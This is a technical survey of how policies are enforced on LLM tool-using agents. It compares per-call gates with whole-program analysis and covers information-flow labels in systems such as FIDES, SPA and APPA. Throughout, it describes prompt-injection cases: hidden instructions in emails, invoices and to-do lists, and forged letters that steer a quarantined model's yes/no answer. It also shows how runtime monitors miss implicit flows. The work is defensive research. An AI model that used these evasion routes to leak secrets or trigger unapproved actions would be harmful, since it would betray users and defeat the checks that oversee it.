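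The plan now in effect contains its own gate. Security researchers call this an *inlined reference monitor*, and Hamlen and colleagues treat it as a form of program rewriting. A tool could insert the test automatically, or the planner could add it after the analyser rejects its first attempt. Either way, the comparison happens during the run, and the analyser proves beforehand that the plan cannot issue a refund without it.

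### The message must not depend on the secret

Suppose a bank's agent sends a customer's reference number, 4471, to an outside surveyor who must learn nothing about her balance. The message reveals nothing about the balance if the agent would have sent 4471 whatever the balance was, but it may reveal a lot if the plan computed the number from the balance. The text is the same in both cases, and the difference is in what the agent would have sent if the balance had been different.

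Clarkson and Schneider call a rule of this kind a *hyperproperty*. An ordinary rule says which traces are lawful, whereas a hyperproperty says which whole sets of traces are lawful. One of their examples is *observational determinism*:

for all σ, σ′ in T: start(σ) ≈ start(σ′) ⇒ σ ≈ σ′

The sign ≈ means "looks the same to somebody without access to the secret". If two runs start out looking the same to that person, they must go on looking the same. Ordinary temporal logics can't express this, because each formula refers to one run at a time. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues designed logics whose formulas can refer to several runs at once in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, and gave an algorithm for checking systems against those formulas.

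The surveyor rule has a convenient feature, which is that two traces are always enough to show a violation. An analyser can exploit this by *self-composition*, which means reasoning about two copies of the plan side by side:

```
assume request_1 == request_2     # balance_1 and balance_2 may differ

message_1 = write_message(request_1, balance_1)
message_2 = write_message(request_2, balance_2)

prove message_1 == message_2
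```

This is now an ordinary safety property of the doubled program, so an ordinary verifier can try to prove it. Clarkson and Schneider proved that whenever some fixed number k of traces is enough to show a violation, the reduction works with k copies of the program instead of two.

If a language model writes the message, its wording may vary from run to run, so the two copies can differ even when the balance had no effect. Looser definitions of secrecy allow for this variation. One of them, *generalised noninterference*, requires that for any two runs there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the publicly visible events of the other. But a set of traces that violates this definition can satisfy it once the missing run is added, so no finite number of traces proves a violation, and self-composition no longer applies. Analysers for agents mostly use labels instead, as ACE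 does.

A gate can protect the balance only by enforcing a stricter rule about single traces, such as forbidding all messages to outsiders after the agent has read a balance, or blocking any message with a secret label. LLMbda's labels enforce such a rule during the run, and the theorem shows that the rule implies noninterference. But such a gate also blocks messages that would have revealed nothing.

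Blocking some runs of a program can even create a leak. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a program that unpredictably chooses whether to print 0, 1 or a secret bit. It can print either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs doesn't depend on the secret. But removing every run whose output differs from the secret bit leaves a program that always prints the secret. This can't happen with safety properties, because removing runs from a set that satisfies a safety property never makes the set violate it. A gate designed to enforce rules about single runs may therefore do harm if someone relies on it for secrecy.

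### Stopping halfway

In the refund limit example, suppose a customer wants to cancel three reservations that cost $180, $240 and $130. An agent in the ordinary loop cancels and refunds the first two, for a total of $420. It then cancels the third, which no rule forbids, but the gate blocks the refund because it would bring the total to $550, over the limit. The customer has lost the booking and $130, even though every call that ran was allowed.

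Before the agent had cancelled anything, a whole-program analysis would reject a plan that refunded all three reservations without a test. It would pass the version with the guard, which tests before cancelling and therefore leaves the last reservation booked and lets the agent tell the customer why. The refund rule doesn't require this order, so a plan that cancelled first and tested afterwards would also pass unless the policy had a rule linking each cancellation to its refund. Like a rule about reading a file back, that rule concerns later actions, so an analyser can check it in advance but a gate can't enforce it.

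Hamlen and colleagues list finding violations before a program runs as a practical advantage of static analysis, even though their theory ranks it as the weaker method. A monitor may detect a violation arbitrarily late, and only in some runs, and the operator may then have to roll back a half-finished computation. Many tool calls can't be undone. For example, an agent can't unsend an email, and it may be unable to restore a cancelled flight booking because the airline has sold the seat.

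Even if every call can be undone, a gate can't always guarantee that they will be undone. Basin and colleagues consider a rule that after a failure, a system must undo its completed actions in reverse order before it continues. A monitor could enforce this rule if it could prevent failures, but it can only observe them. If a system performs two actions, fails, undoes the later one and fails again before undoing the earlier one, the second failure breaks the rule.

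### Refusing plans that would have done no harm

Rejecting plans before they run causes false alarms. If the lookup's contract allows any positive price, the analyser must reject a plan that issues a refund without checking the price, even when the reservation would have cost only $80 and a gate would have allowed the refund.

Basin and colleagues call an enforcement mechanism *transparent* if it never stops a run that obeys the policy. When a policy meets the conditions of their theorem, a monitor such as the gate can be both sound and transparent. A static analysis of programs in a general-purpose language usually has to give up transparency. Hamlen and colleagues use the example of a rule that a program must eventually stop. An analyser could enforce this rule by accepting only programs that stop within 100 steps, but it would then reject every program that needs 101.

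A false rejection matters less if the planner can repair the plan. Adding a guard for the $500 limit takes one line, and the agent hasn't yet done anything it would need to undo. ACE's refusal to email a bank's opening hours is harder to fix because the label applies to the whole app, so rewording the plan won't change it.

A gate is no longer transparent when it enforces a stricter rule than its owner wanted. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter policy always enforces the original one too, and that the strictest policy permits no runs. A gate that blocks all messages after the agent reads a balance also blocks messages that don't reveal the balance. For rules about secrets, then, both methods reject harmless behaviour.

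| Kind of policy | Example | Per-call gate | Whole-program analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety property about the order of calls | Check flown status before cancelling | Enforces it, if every cancellation passes through the gate | Proves it for the plan, if the tool contracts are correct and the agent follows the plan |
| Safety property that depends on run-time values | Refund at most $500 in total | Enforces it exactly, if the gate receives every refund | Needs a limit in the contracts or a test in the plan; otherwise rejects harmless plans |
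| Safety property that the clock can break | Refund within three minutes of cancelling | Can detect a violation but not prevent it | Needs a reliable time limit for every step |
| Liveness property | Read a file back after writing it | Can only refuse to let the task end | Proves that the plan includes the read, if the plan always ends; the tools must also return |
| Hyperproperty | The message must not depend on the secret | Must enforce a stricter rule, which blocks some harmless messages | Can compare copies of the plan or follow labels; may reject harmless plans |

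## What happens when the next step depends on a tool's result?

Whole-program analysis requires the planner to write the entire program before any tool has returned a result. How serious a problem this is depends on what the missing result is for.

Sometimes a tool's result only fills in an argument for the next call. If a user asks her agent to forward her three latest emails to a colleague in a Slack message, the agent needs the same two calls whatever the emails say. Sometimes the result determines which branch already in the plan to follow, as the age of the booking did in the cancellation plan. And sometimes it requires steps that nobody could have written beforehand. For example, a user might ask the agent to complete the tasks due today in her to-do app, and those tasks could be anything.

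| What the result does | Task | What whole-program analysis can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Fills an argument | Send my three latest emails to a colleague | Which tools run, in what order, and who gets the message, but not what it says |
| Picks a branch already written | Create a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting | The agent creates at most one event and changes nothing else, whatever the emails say |
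| Calls for new steps | Complete the tasks due today | The agent reads the list; nothing about what it does next |

These tasks are based on examples from Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, which describes an agent called FIDES that they built at Microsoft. They call a task *data independent* if one sequence of calls solves it whatever data the tools hold. Write S(d) for the set of call sequences that solve the task when the data is d. The task is data independent if

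⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d

The email task qualifies if the message argument is a reference to the stored emails, because the reference is the same whatever the emails contain. The calendar and to-do tasks are both data dependent, but they are very different for an analyser because the calendar task can be written as one program with a branch and the to-do task can't.

### Using a result without reading it

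FIDES works in the ordinary agent loop and checks the labels on each tool call, so it never has a whole program to analyse. But its way of handling results would work equally well in a plan program.

Its examples use a simple policy: a tool call is safe if the model generated it from trusted inputs. An ordinary agent breaks this policy on the email task. By the time it sends the message, the model has read three emails that anybody could have written. FIDES avoids this by storing the emails in a *variable* and giving the planner only the variable's name:

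```
1. read_emails(number=3)
2. send_message(to=user, message=#read_emails_0)
```

Just before the second call runs, FIDES replaces `#read_emails_0` with the emails. The planner chose the tool and the recipient without reading the emails, so both choices are trusted. The message text is still untrusted, but a policy can allow untrusted message text while forbidding an untrusted recipient. FIDES hides only the parts of a result that are less trusted than what the planner has already read, so the planner might see an email's date but not its subject or body.

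If the user wants a summary instead, the planner calls `query_llm`, which passes the variable to a quarantined model and stores the answer in a new variable. A malicious email could still make the summary false or empty.

### A meeting request in an email

Hidden variables aren't enough for the calendar task, because whether the planner should create an event depends on what they contain. FIDES gives the planner an `inspect` action, which copies a variable's contents into its context. The context then becomes as untrusted as the contents. If the planner inspected the emails themselves, it would read any instructions in them, and the policy would block the calendar call.

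So the planner first has the quarantined model reduce the emails to a yes or a no:

```
1. read_emails(number=3)
2. query_llm("Is there a meeting request?", #read_emails_0, output=bool)
3. inspect(#query_llm_0)
4. query_llm("Extract the event details", #read_emails_0, output=event_details)
5. set_event(#query_llm_1)
```

If the answer is no, the agent stops after step 3. The software enforces the answer's format by *constrained decoding*, which restricts the model to text that fits the format as it generates its answer. The planner can also ask for a choice from a list, such as `schedule_meeting`, `out_of_office_reply` or `forward_email`.

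Costa and colleagues add these types to the labels, in order of how much information each can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

The answer in step 2 gets the label (untrusted, bool), while free text from the same emails would get (untrusted, string). A policy can then let the agent create an event after inspecting an untrusted Boolean, but not after inspecting untrusted text. The researchers justify this exception to the rule about trusted inputs by arguing that a Boolean alone is unlikely to carry a prompt injection.

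### Why one bit exposes the planner to less

Suppose an email has 1,000 characters, each from an alphabet of 64. Whoever writes it can choose any of 64¹⁰⁰⁰ possible emails, including one that the planner would obey. After step 3 in the list above, the planner's context can end only in "true" or "false". An attacker who controls every word of the emails can choose only between those two, and the user has already specified what to do in each case.

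A choice among k options carries log₂ k bits, so the Boolean carries one bit, a choice from a list of eight carries three, and the email carries up to 6,000.

Each additional yes-or-no question the planner asks doubles the number of forms its context can take, so twenty answers allow more than a million. The attacker still can't write a sentence into that context, but he may be able to steer the planner by choosing any combination of answers. A policy that is safe for one Boolean may therefore not be safe for twenty.

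The answer can also be wrong, because an email might cause the quarantined model to report a meeting request that nobody made. The details from step 4 also contain much more than one bit, since they include the time and the participants, which an attacker might choose. The Boolean protects only the decision to create an event, so the policy must separately specify whether the event may contain untrusted details.

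The same task as a plan program would be:

```
emails = read_emails(3)
wanted = query_llm("Is there a meeting request?", emails, bool)

if wanted:
    details = query_llm("Extract the event details", emails, event_details)
    set_event(details)
```

An analyser can prove that neither path through the program sends an email or deletes a file, and that only one path creates an event. The FIDES gate can't prove this, because the planner can issue any permitted call once it has the answer. An attacker has little influence over that choice, but the planner could still make an ordinary mistake.

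### How many tasks FIDES completed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attacks. The second column shows the share of data-dependent tasks, which make up about 20 of the benchmark's 97 tasks.

| Domain | Data-dependent tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
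| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With label checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the ordinary agent on average, and 16 points more when both used o1, a stronger reasoning model. In a separate security test, no attack got past the checks after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly. Travel is the exception in the table. Its policies allow many tools to run after the agent has read untrusted data, so the checks did not lower the ordinary agent's completion rate, while GPT-4o had trouble using the variables correctly. With o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks.

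The tested version left out constrained decoding, which most AgentDojo tasks don't need, so the figures are evidence about hidden variables and the quarantined model but not about one-bit answers. Both models are old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes with variable names.

Many of the banking failures were intended, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to block. A Boolean can't help in these cases because it can't convey an instruction that nobody foresaw.

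### Paying Monday's invoice on Tuesday

An agent that plans first and never shows tool results to its planner has trouble when a later request refers to those results. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a supplier's invoice on Monday and says on Tuesday, "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". Tuesday's planner needs a record that the invoice exists, but if it reads the invoice itself, it also reads any instructions that somebody hid there.

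SPA, the system they built, stores each result in three parts: the value, its label and a description. The description gives the format of the result, what it means and why the agent wanted it. Monday's planner wrote the explanatory parts before any tool ran, so no text from the invoice is in them. Tuesday's planner sees only the description, and can refer to the invoice without reading it. In simplified notation, its plan might be:

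```
retrieve   mondays_invoice                        -> invoice
tool       pay(invoice.account, invoice.amount)   -> receipt
display    receipt
```

Every SPA plan consists of six kinds of step:

| Step | What it does |
|---|---|
| `retrieve` | Loads a stored result together with its label |
| `tool` | Calls a tool |
| `q-llm` | Has the quarantined model turn text into structured data |
| `display` | Shows something to the user |
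| `condition` | Takes one of two branches |
| `loop` | Runs some steps once for each item in a collection |

The language has no arithmetic or text templates, and a guard can only compare two values or test whether a value exists. These limits let an analyser read the source of every argument directly from the plan, but they also rule out some useful plans. The earlier plan that kept refunds under $500 had to add them up, so in SPA it would need a separate tool for addition.

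Before the plan runs, SPA checks the secrecy and trust labels at every step. As in ACE, the steps inside a branch take on the label of the data that decided the branch. The invoice still has its untrusted label from Monday. If the payment tool accepts only trusted account numbers, SPA rejects Tuesday's plan. This protects the user from a forged invoice but also stops her from paying a genuine one.

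SPA would also reject the calendar plan if the calendar tool required trusted inputs. In SPA, the quarantined model's answer is never more trusted than the text it read, even when the answer is a single bit, so the branch that depends on the answer is untrusted, as is the call inside it. Unlike SPA, FIDES can make an exception for Booleans.

SPA gives its planner one attempt per request and ends the request with an error if the plan is rejected. Girrens and Wang allowed only one so that repeated attempts could not become a channel for an attacker's data. SOTERIA, by contrast, lets its planner repair a rejected plan.

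With GPT-5.4-nano as the model and no attacks, the label checks reduced SPA's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks from 53.0 to 29.0 percent. To test the memory, the researchers divided the same 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests. The checks reduced completion in that test from 62.5 to 35.3 percent. On the original tasks, the checks rejected the plan in about 53 percent of runs, typically because the plan passed an untrusted result to a tool that required a trusted one.

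The memory worked fairly well. With the checks on, later plans retrieved the stored result they needed in 89.9 percent of the cases where an earlier request had stored it. The tests show less about whether the checks stop delayed attacks, because those attacks rarely succeeded even without the checks. They succeeded in 0.2 percent of the multi-request runs with the checks on, and in 0.6 percent when the researchers turned the checks off and showed the planner the stored values.

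### Reading untrusted data in a side branch

Labels also get in the way of agents that run for a long time in the ordinary loop. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, describe a support agent that reads a public issue tracker and then has to update a company's internal database. Their gate keeps one label for the whole run, made up of the set R of people who may see its data and a trust level t. When the agent reads something with the label (R′, t′), the run's label changes:

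(R, t) becomes (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

The set of readers can only shrink and the trust level can only fall. Once the agent has read the public page, the gate blocks every later write to the database, even if the page was harmless. The researchers prove that further reading cannot lift the block.

APPA lets the agent start a *side branch*, which is a temporary copy of the run with the same conversation and the same label. Before the side branch reads the page, the main run fixes the form of the answer:

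```
{ticket_id: int, severity: enum, component: enum}
```

The side branch reads the page and returns the three values. APPA then discards the side branch's conversation, so the page's text never reaches the main run. If there are four levels of severity, eight components and a million ticket numbers, there are 32 million possible answers, or about 25 bits. That is much more than the FIDES Boolean, but still too little to hold a sentence. APPA does not allow free text or unbounded numbers in these answers.

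An answer in the correct form can still be false. For example, a malicious page could get the side branch to report a trivial fault as critical. The operator must therefore decide whether the main run may treat the answer as trusted. If not, the answer stays untrusted, and accepting it would still lower the main run's label.

The side branch has to start with the main run's label. If it started with a clean one, an agent that had read a secret could open a side branch and send the secret from there. Unlike a quarantined model, a side branch can call tools, and discarding the branch doesn't undo what those calls did, such as sending an email. APPA keeps the calls in a shared log so that later checks can take them into account.

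With three recent models, APPA completed between 64.2 and 76.7 percent of tasks on AgentThreatBench, a public benchmark of attacks on agents, and between 87 and 91 percent on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. The best evidence that the side branches help is a test in which GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88 percent of Bench-Corp tasks with the full system and 56.5 percent without them.

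Kravchenko and colleagues tested their own system, and their Bench-Corp runs repeat the same 20 scenarios, so the runs are not independent tasks. They left out AgentDojo because current models already resist its attacks and its tasks are short, so APPA's figures can't be compared with the AgentDojo results for FIDES and SPA. They also ran FIDES on Bench-Corp. The two configurations they tried completed between 36 and 46 percent of tasks, but the policies they gave FIDES left out several rules that Bench-Corp tests.

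### Writing a new plan after seeing the results

To handle the to-do list, the agent has to read it and then write steps for whatever is on it, which is called *replanning*. One program reads the list, and a second carries out the tasks. A verifier can check each program completely before it starts, but whether the whole run obeys the policy depends on what the verifier carries over from one program to the next.

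If the first program refunds $300 and the second refunds another $300, each is within the $500 limit on total refunds when the count restarts from zero, but the customer has received $600. Losing the record can also cause false alarms. If the first program confirms that no flight on RES123 has been flown and the second cancels the reservation, a verifier with an empty record rejects the second program for skipping the check.

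Both problems go away if the verifier starts each stage from the actual trace. Write τ for the calls made so far and P for the next program. The verifier then has to prove:

for every possible run ρ of P, the trace τ followed by ρ obeys the policy

If each program passes this test before it runs, and the tool contracts are right, the whole trace is lawful at the end of every stage. The verifier can also use real values, so once the agent has looked up a reservation and found that it cost $80, the proof no longer has to cover every positive price.

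Rules that require a later action are still hard to check when the agent works in stages. Suppose a rule requires the agent to read back every file it writes. If the agent writes a file in one stage and plans to read it in the next, the first program fails the check because its trace ends with an unread file. The verifier can require each program to satisfy the rule by itself. Or it can accept any trace that a later program could still make compliant, as Agent-C does, but then it can't guarantee that a later program will do so.

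The labels of everything the planner has read must also carry over to the whole of any new program it writes. Suppose a stranger can add entries to the to-do list, and the planner reads them before writing the second program. Every tool name and argument in that program may then reflect what the stranger wanted, including a recipient's address that looks like an ordinary constant. If the verifier treated such constants as trusted, untrusted data would become trusted by passing through the planner.

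Like a gate, replanning can leave a task half finished. One program might cancel a booking before the verifier rejects the next program, which issues the refund. Putting the lookups in the first program and all the changes in the second helps prevent this. If a customer wants to cancel all her reservations, the first program would fetch the list. If there are three, the second can contain all three cancellations and their refunds, and the verifier can check them together before the agent cancels anything.

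### When each plan is a single call

If the agent replans after every call, each program contains one call and no branches, and the verifier has to prove that τ followed by that call obeys the policy. SOTERIA's SpecMonitor makes the same test before each call, so whole-program analysis of one-call programs is a per-call gate that takes earlier calls into account. Longer programs extend the guarantee to more future calls, and if the agent never replans, the guarantee covers the whole task.

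This helps interpret a claim in the survey by Dantas and colleagues. They write that verification before execution needs the complete plan, while checks during the run can handle plans the agent generates as it goes but can't verify actions it hasn't generated yet. Of the 38 studies they cover, 15 check before execution, and most of those need a finite workflow specified in advance. A reader could conclude that static analysis is useless for plans written at run time.

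SOTERIA is a counterexample to that reading. It writes a new plan after each customer message. In the test with sub-plans described earlier, nearly all of those plans passed. The analyser needs the complete text of a plan before that plan runs, but the agent may already have been working for an hour by then. The survey's point about actions that haven't been generated yet still holds, because SOTERIA's proof for one turn can't cover the plan it will write in the next.

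SOTERIA also shows how the work can be divided between the two checks. In the encoding He and colleagues describe, each plan's proof starts with empty call logs, while the SpecMonitor compares each call with all the calls made so far. On that description, a limit that spans several turns depends on the monitor. A flown-status check from an earlier turn would not help prove that a cancellation in a later turn is allowed, so the planner would have to include the check again.

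Replanning costs money as well. With GPT-5.4-mini, an airline conversation cost $0.125 with SOTERIA and $0.031 without a guardrail. The researchers attribute the difference to making a new plan at each turn. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs that need only one plan each, SOTERIA was cheaper, at $0.033 against $0.045.

### Writing every branch in advance

A planner can sometimes avoid replanning by providing for every case at the start, an approach called *contingent planning*. For the to-do list, the program could loop over the entries and have a quarantined model sort each one into a listed option, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email. The program would have a branch for each option and another that leaves any other task to the user, who would have to do it herself or ask for a new plan. An analyser could then check the program against the policy, whatever the list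 contains.

Deciding whether any plan can succeed in every case is much harder than checking a given plan. In 2004 Jussi Rintanen proved that this decision problem is complete for doubly exponential time when the planner can observe only part of the situation. In the worst case, the time needed grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the problem's description. Checking a given plan without loops is easier because one bad run is enough to refute it, and no run is longer than the plan. But the plan may be enormous if it needs a separate branch for every combination of results.

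The difficulty comes from requiring the plan to complete the task in every case. A plan that only has to obey the policy is easy to find, because a plan that stops immediately obeys it. SOTERIA's halting states let a planner write branches for the cases it can handle and have the plan stop safely in the others. The agent can then ask the customer what to do and plan again from the answer.

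## Can the choice of branch leak a secret or serve an attacker?

A plan with a branch for each case acts differently in each case, and anyone who can observe the difference learns something about the data behind it. Suppose a clinic's agent runs this plan:

```
result = get_test_result("patient 17")
if result == "positive":
    send_message(supplier, "Please call us.")
finish()
```

The planner wrote the message before any tool returned a result, and the plan copies nothing from the medical record into it. But a supplier who knows the plan learns that the patient tested positive if the message arrives, and that she didn't if it doesn't. This is an *implicit flow*, in which information passes through the choice of branch, whereas an *explicit flow* copies the data itself.

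The supplier learns at most one bit on average. If one patient in 100 tests positive, the average is only about 0.08 bits, because he nearly always receives no message, as he expects. But when a patient does test positive, the message fully reveals her result to him.

A loop can reveal much more:

```
for c in common_conditions:
    if c in record.diagnoses:
        send_message(supplier, c)
```

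If the public list `common_conditions` has 20 entries, there are 2²⁰ (more than a million) possible sets of messages. The supplier learns every diagnosis on the list that applies to the patient, although every word he received came from public data. If all the messages were identical and he could only count them, there would be 21 possible outcomes, or about 4.4 bits.

### The condition's label covers the whole branch

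The standard defence goes back to a 1977 paper by Dorothy and Peter Denning. As Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* (2010), describe it, the analyser treats everything done under a condition as if it depended on the data in that condition. It keeps a running label, called the *program-counter label* or pc, and raises it on entering a branch with guard g:

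pc′ = pc ⊔ L(g)

A call to an app f inside the branch must then satisfy

pc′ ⊔ L(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ L(xₙ) ⊑ L(f)

In the clinic's plan, the message text has the empty label, but the guard has the label {medical}. If the supplier's message app has no medical clearance, the check fails and the analyser rejects the plan. At `finish()`, the running label returns to its earlier value, because the run reaches that call whichever branch it takes.

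The rule keeps everything the supplier could observe out of both arms of the branch, so a positive and a negative result look the same to him. The analyser therefore doesn't need a separate check for what he could infer from silence. The rule also causes false alarms, because the analyser would reject a plan that sent the same text on both arms, even though that plan would reveal nothing.

### What a monitor misses on the branch not taken

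A monitor could apply the same rule during the run, raising the label of any variable that the program changes under a secret guard. Russo and Sabelfeld show how this goes wrong with a short program, adapted here to the clinic:

```
answer = True
flag   = False
if result == "positive": flag = True
if not flag:             answer = False
send_message(supplier, answer)
```

At the end, `answer` is true exactly when the test was positive. The monitor follows one run at a time:

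| Step | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| `flag = True` | Runs under a secret guard, so `flag` becomes secret | Skipped, so `flag` stays public |
| `answer = False` | Skipped, so `answer` stays public | Runs under a public guard, so `answer` stays public |
| Message to the supplier | True, with a public label | False, with a public label |

The monitor lets the message through in both runs. It goes wrong in the negative run, where `flag` stays false only because the result was negative, but nothing happened that the monitor could have recorded. A static analysis examines both arms and finds that the first branch might change `flag`, so it marks `flag` as secret whatever the result, then marks `answer` as secret too, and rejects the program.

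Russo and Sabelfeld prove that no cleverer monitor of this type can avoid the problem. They consider four properties:

1. The monitor doesn't look ahead. Its decisions don't depend on code that comes later.
2. It doesn't look aside. Its decisions don't depend on the code in branches that the run skips.
3. It is sound, so somebody who observes only public outputs learns nothing about the secrets, except possibly from whether the program keeps going.
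4. It is permissive. If a standard static analysis, published by Hunt and Sands in 2006, accepts a program, the monitor lets that program run unchanged.

No monitor can have all four. The proof uses two harmless variants of the program above. One deletes `answer = False`, so the supplier always receives "true", and the other deletes `flag = True`, so he always receives "false". The static analysis accepts both, so a permissive monitor must let both run. On a positive result, the leaky program differs from the first variant only in code that the run skips, so a monitor that doesn't look aside must allow that run too. On a negative result, the same argument applies with the second variant. The monitor therefore allows both runs of the leaky program, which send different messages.

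The theorem assumes that a variable's label can change during the run, a property called *flow sensitivity*. Russo and Sabelfeld prove the theorem for a small language with two labels, but it also holds for richer languages, because the same counterexample can be written in them. Without permissiveness, the other three properties are easy to achieve, since a monitor that stops every program at the first step has all three.

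The theorem is about programs, but much the same tradeoff applies to a per-call gate on an ordinary agent loop, which has no other branches to read. The gate can either raise the label of the whole run as soon as the agent reads a secret, as APPA does, and block many harmless calls, or let some implicit flows through.

### Fixed labels and hybrid monitors

Monitors do better when each variable keeps the label it starts with. *From Dynamic to Static and Back* (Sabelfeld and Russo, 2009) shows that a purely dynamic monitor then gives the same assurance as a Denning-style static analysis. It is also more permissive, because it flags only violations on the path that the run takes. This result contradicts what the paper describes as a common belief, that monitoring is a poor match for security because a monitor on one path misses what the program might have done on others.

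Suppose `flag` in the clinic's program is permanently public. On a positive result, the monitor stops the program at `flag = True`, because a secret guard may not decide the value of a public variable. On a negative result, the program continues and sends "false". The supplier receives either "false" or nothing, so it can still tell the two results apart. The two methods give "the same assurance" under a definition of security that ignores leaks from a program stopping early. But here the static analysis would have rejected the program before it ran, and the supplier would have learned nothing.

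Fixed labels are also awkward to program with, because a variable that once held a test result stays labeled secret even after the program overwrites it with the clinic's opening hours.

*Hybrid monitors* keep changeable labels but give up the second property. When the program reaches a secret guard, the monitor reads the arm that the run will skip and lists the variables that arm might have changed. Where the two arms rejoin, it raises the labels of those variables as well. On a negative result, it would find `flag = True` in the skipped arm and mark `flag` as secret. `answer` then becomes secret too, and the monitor can stop the message. Russo and Sabelfeld prove that monitors of this kind are sound and accept every program that the static analysis accepts. They also accept some programs that the analysis rejects, such as one with a leaky branch behind a public guard that is always false.

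A hybrid monitor needs the text of the skipped arm, so it suits agents that write a plan program first. Somebody would also have to state in the tools' contracts what the tools in that arm might have changed. No planner can write the `flag` program above in SPA's plan language, because Girrens and Wang let a plan set each variable only once, and a variable set inside a branch doesn't exist outside it.

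### When an attacker chooses the branch

Trust labels follow the same rule. Everything under an untrusted guard counts as untrusted, because somebody who can't write an action may still decide whether it happens. Suppose an airline refunds passengers who are too ill to fly:

```
letter = read_attachment(email)
ill = query_llm("Does a doctor say the passenger is too ill to fly?", letter, bool)

if ill:
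    cancel_reservation(rid)
    refund(rid, price)
else:
    explain_refusal()
```

An instruction hidden in the letter can't add a bank transfer to this plan or change the refund amount, but it might get the quarantined model to answer "yes". A forged letter with no hidden instruction might do the same. In both cases, the agent makes only calls that the verifier has approved. The verifier proved that every refund follows a "yes", but that proof doesn't stop a passenger from writing a letter that produces a "yes".

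You can test whether such a branch is dangerous by replacing the untrusted guard with a coin toss and verifying the plan again. If the plan obeys the policy however the coin lands, an attacker who controls the guard can't make it break the policy. A plan that files incoming emails in one of two folders would probably pass. The refund plan fails because nothing justifies the refund without the guard, so the airline needs better evidence or a person's approval.

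Checking both branches, as if a coin toss chose between them, is only as good as the policy being checked. Suppose an agent should warn its user whenever her bank reports a suspicious payment. An attacker who makes that condition false can suppress the warning without causing a forbidden call, so a policy made up entirely of prohibitions would allow it. The policy also needs a rule that requires the warning. Loops carry a similar risk because an untrusted list can determine how many times an approved action runs, which may mean a hundred refunds where only one would be acceptable.

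Tallam and Miller propose three tiers of control for actions that depend on untrusted data. An agent could read public or open internal data after a basic check of where the inputs came from. This tier has no confirmations, because people who see too many start approving them without reading. Changes within the user's own environment, such as moving a file to a shared folder, would need a quick confirmation if an argument is untrusted. Irreversible or externally visible actions, such as sending an email or a wire transfer, would keep the full checks and need multi-factor approval. Tallam and Miller write about arguments, but the tiers make as much sense for guards. The refund would be in the strictest tier, and a useful confirmation for it would show the employee the letter as well as the amount.

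Monitors can fail to track trust in the same way that they fail to track secrets. Russo and Sabelfeld found this fault in Peter Ørbæk's 1995 scheme for tracking trust. In their counterexample, an attacker's value decides whether a loop runs, and a second loop tests what the first one did. The final variable is still labeled trusted, although the attacker determined its value.

### How four systems label a condition

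ACE represents each branch condition as an invented variable. Li and colleagues give the example of a plan that branches on the first character of a secret, adding "0" to a string in one branch and "1" in the other. In ACE's analysis, both additions become the same flow from the invented variable `&cond1` into the string, so the string becomes secret whichever branch runs. ACE treats loops similarly, making the loop counter an extra input to every app call in the loop body.

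SPA also gives the steps inside a branch the label of its guard, and it checks a loop's body under the label of the collection being looped over. A forbidden tool call makes SPA reject the whole plan, but if a message on the user's screen would include a forbidden item, SPA replaces the item with a redaction marker and shows the rest. Russo and Sabelfeld warn that if a monitor prints a harmless default value inside a secret branch, the value still shows that the branch ran. SPA's marker would presumably have the same effect inside a branch, though only the user would see it.

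FIDES treats secrecy and trust differently. Costa and colleagues label the choice of tool separately from each argument. Their trust policy for consequential actions covers both, but their secrecy policy checks only the arguments that carry information out. The guarantee they prove is accordingly a weaker one called *explicit secrecy*. For each path through a run, let g be the effect of that path on the stored data. Then:

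d₁ ≈ d₂ ⇒ g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

Under this definition, if two sets of data look the same to an outsider, they must still look the same after any one path has acted on both. The definition does not cover which path the run took. The clinic's plan satisfies it because the path that sends the message sends the same text for every positive patient.

FIDES would often block that message anyway. Once the planner has read the test result, anything it writes is labelled secret, including the text of a message. But a public text that FIDES stored earlier keeps its public label, so the planner could still send that text because of what it had read. Costa and colleagues accept leaks through the choice and order of calls because they consider noninterference too restrictive. It would in effect forbid every publicly visible change after any call that might have read a secret.

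Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's guarantees depend on somebody writing a correct policy for every tool. Garby and colleagues observed that CaMeL can also miss a label when a program skips a branch, as happens in the `flag` program. Tallam and Miller describe a STRICT mode that either blocks any call that changes something or requires the user to confirm it. They propose switching this mode on automatically for any loop whose length depends on a secret.

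### Declassification and endorsement

The Denning rule makes labels spread. Suppose the clinic wants its agent to book a follow-up appointment after a positive test. The guard on the booking is secret, so the analyser rejects the plan unless the booking app has medical clearance. If the appointment number then goes into a reminder, the reminder is secret too. Trust labels spread the same way, and SPA's checks cut the number of tasks it completed by nearly half. Girrens and Wang consider this loss inherent in strict rules about trust, because many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on outside information.

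A plan program limits the spread of labels because the running label drops again where the two arms of a branch rejoin. An ordinary agent loop has no such point, and whatever the model has read stays in its context. Costa and colleagues mention a partial remedy from other researchers, which identifies the earlier messages that influenced the model's response and regenerates the response from those messages alone, so the new response needs only their labels.

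Otherwise, somebody has to change a label on purpose. *Declassification* lowers a secrecy label, and *endorsement* raises a trust label. The clinic might declassify the fact that a patient needs an appointment while keeping her diagnosis secret. A company might endorse the account number on an invoice after finding the same number in its own supplier records.

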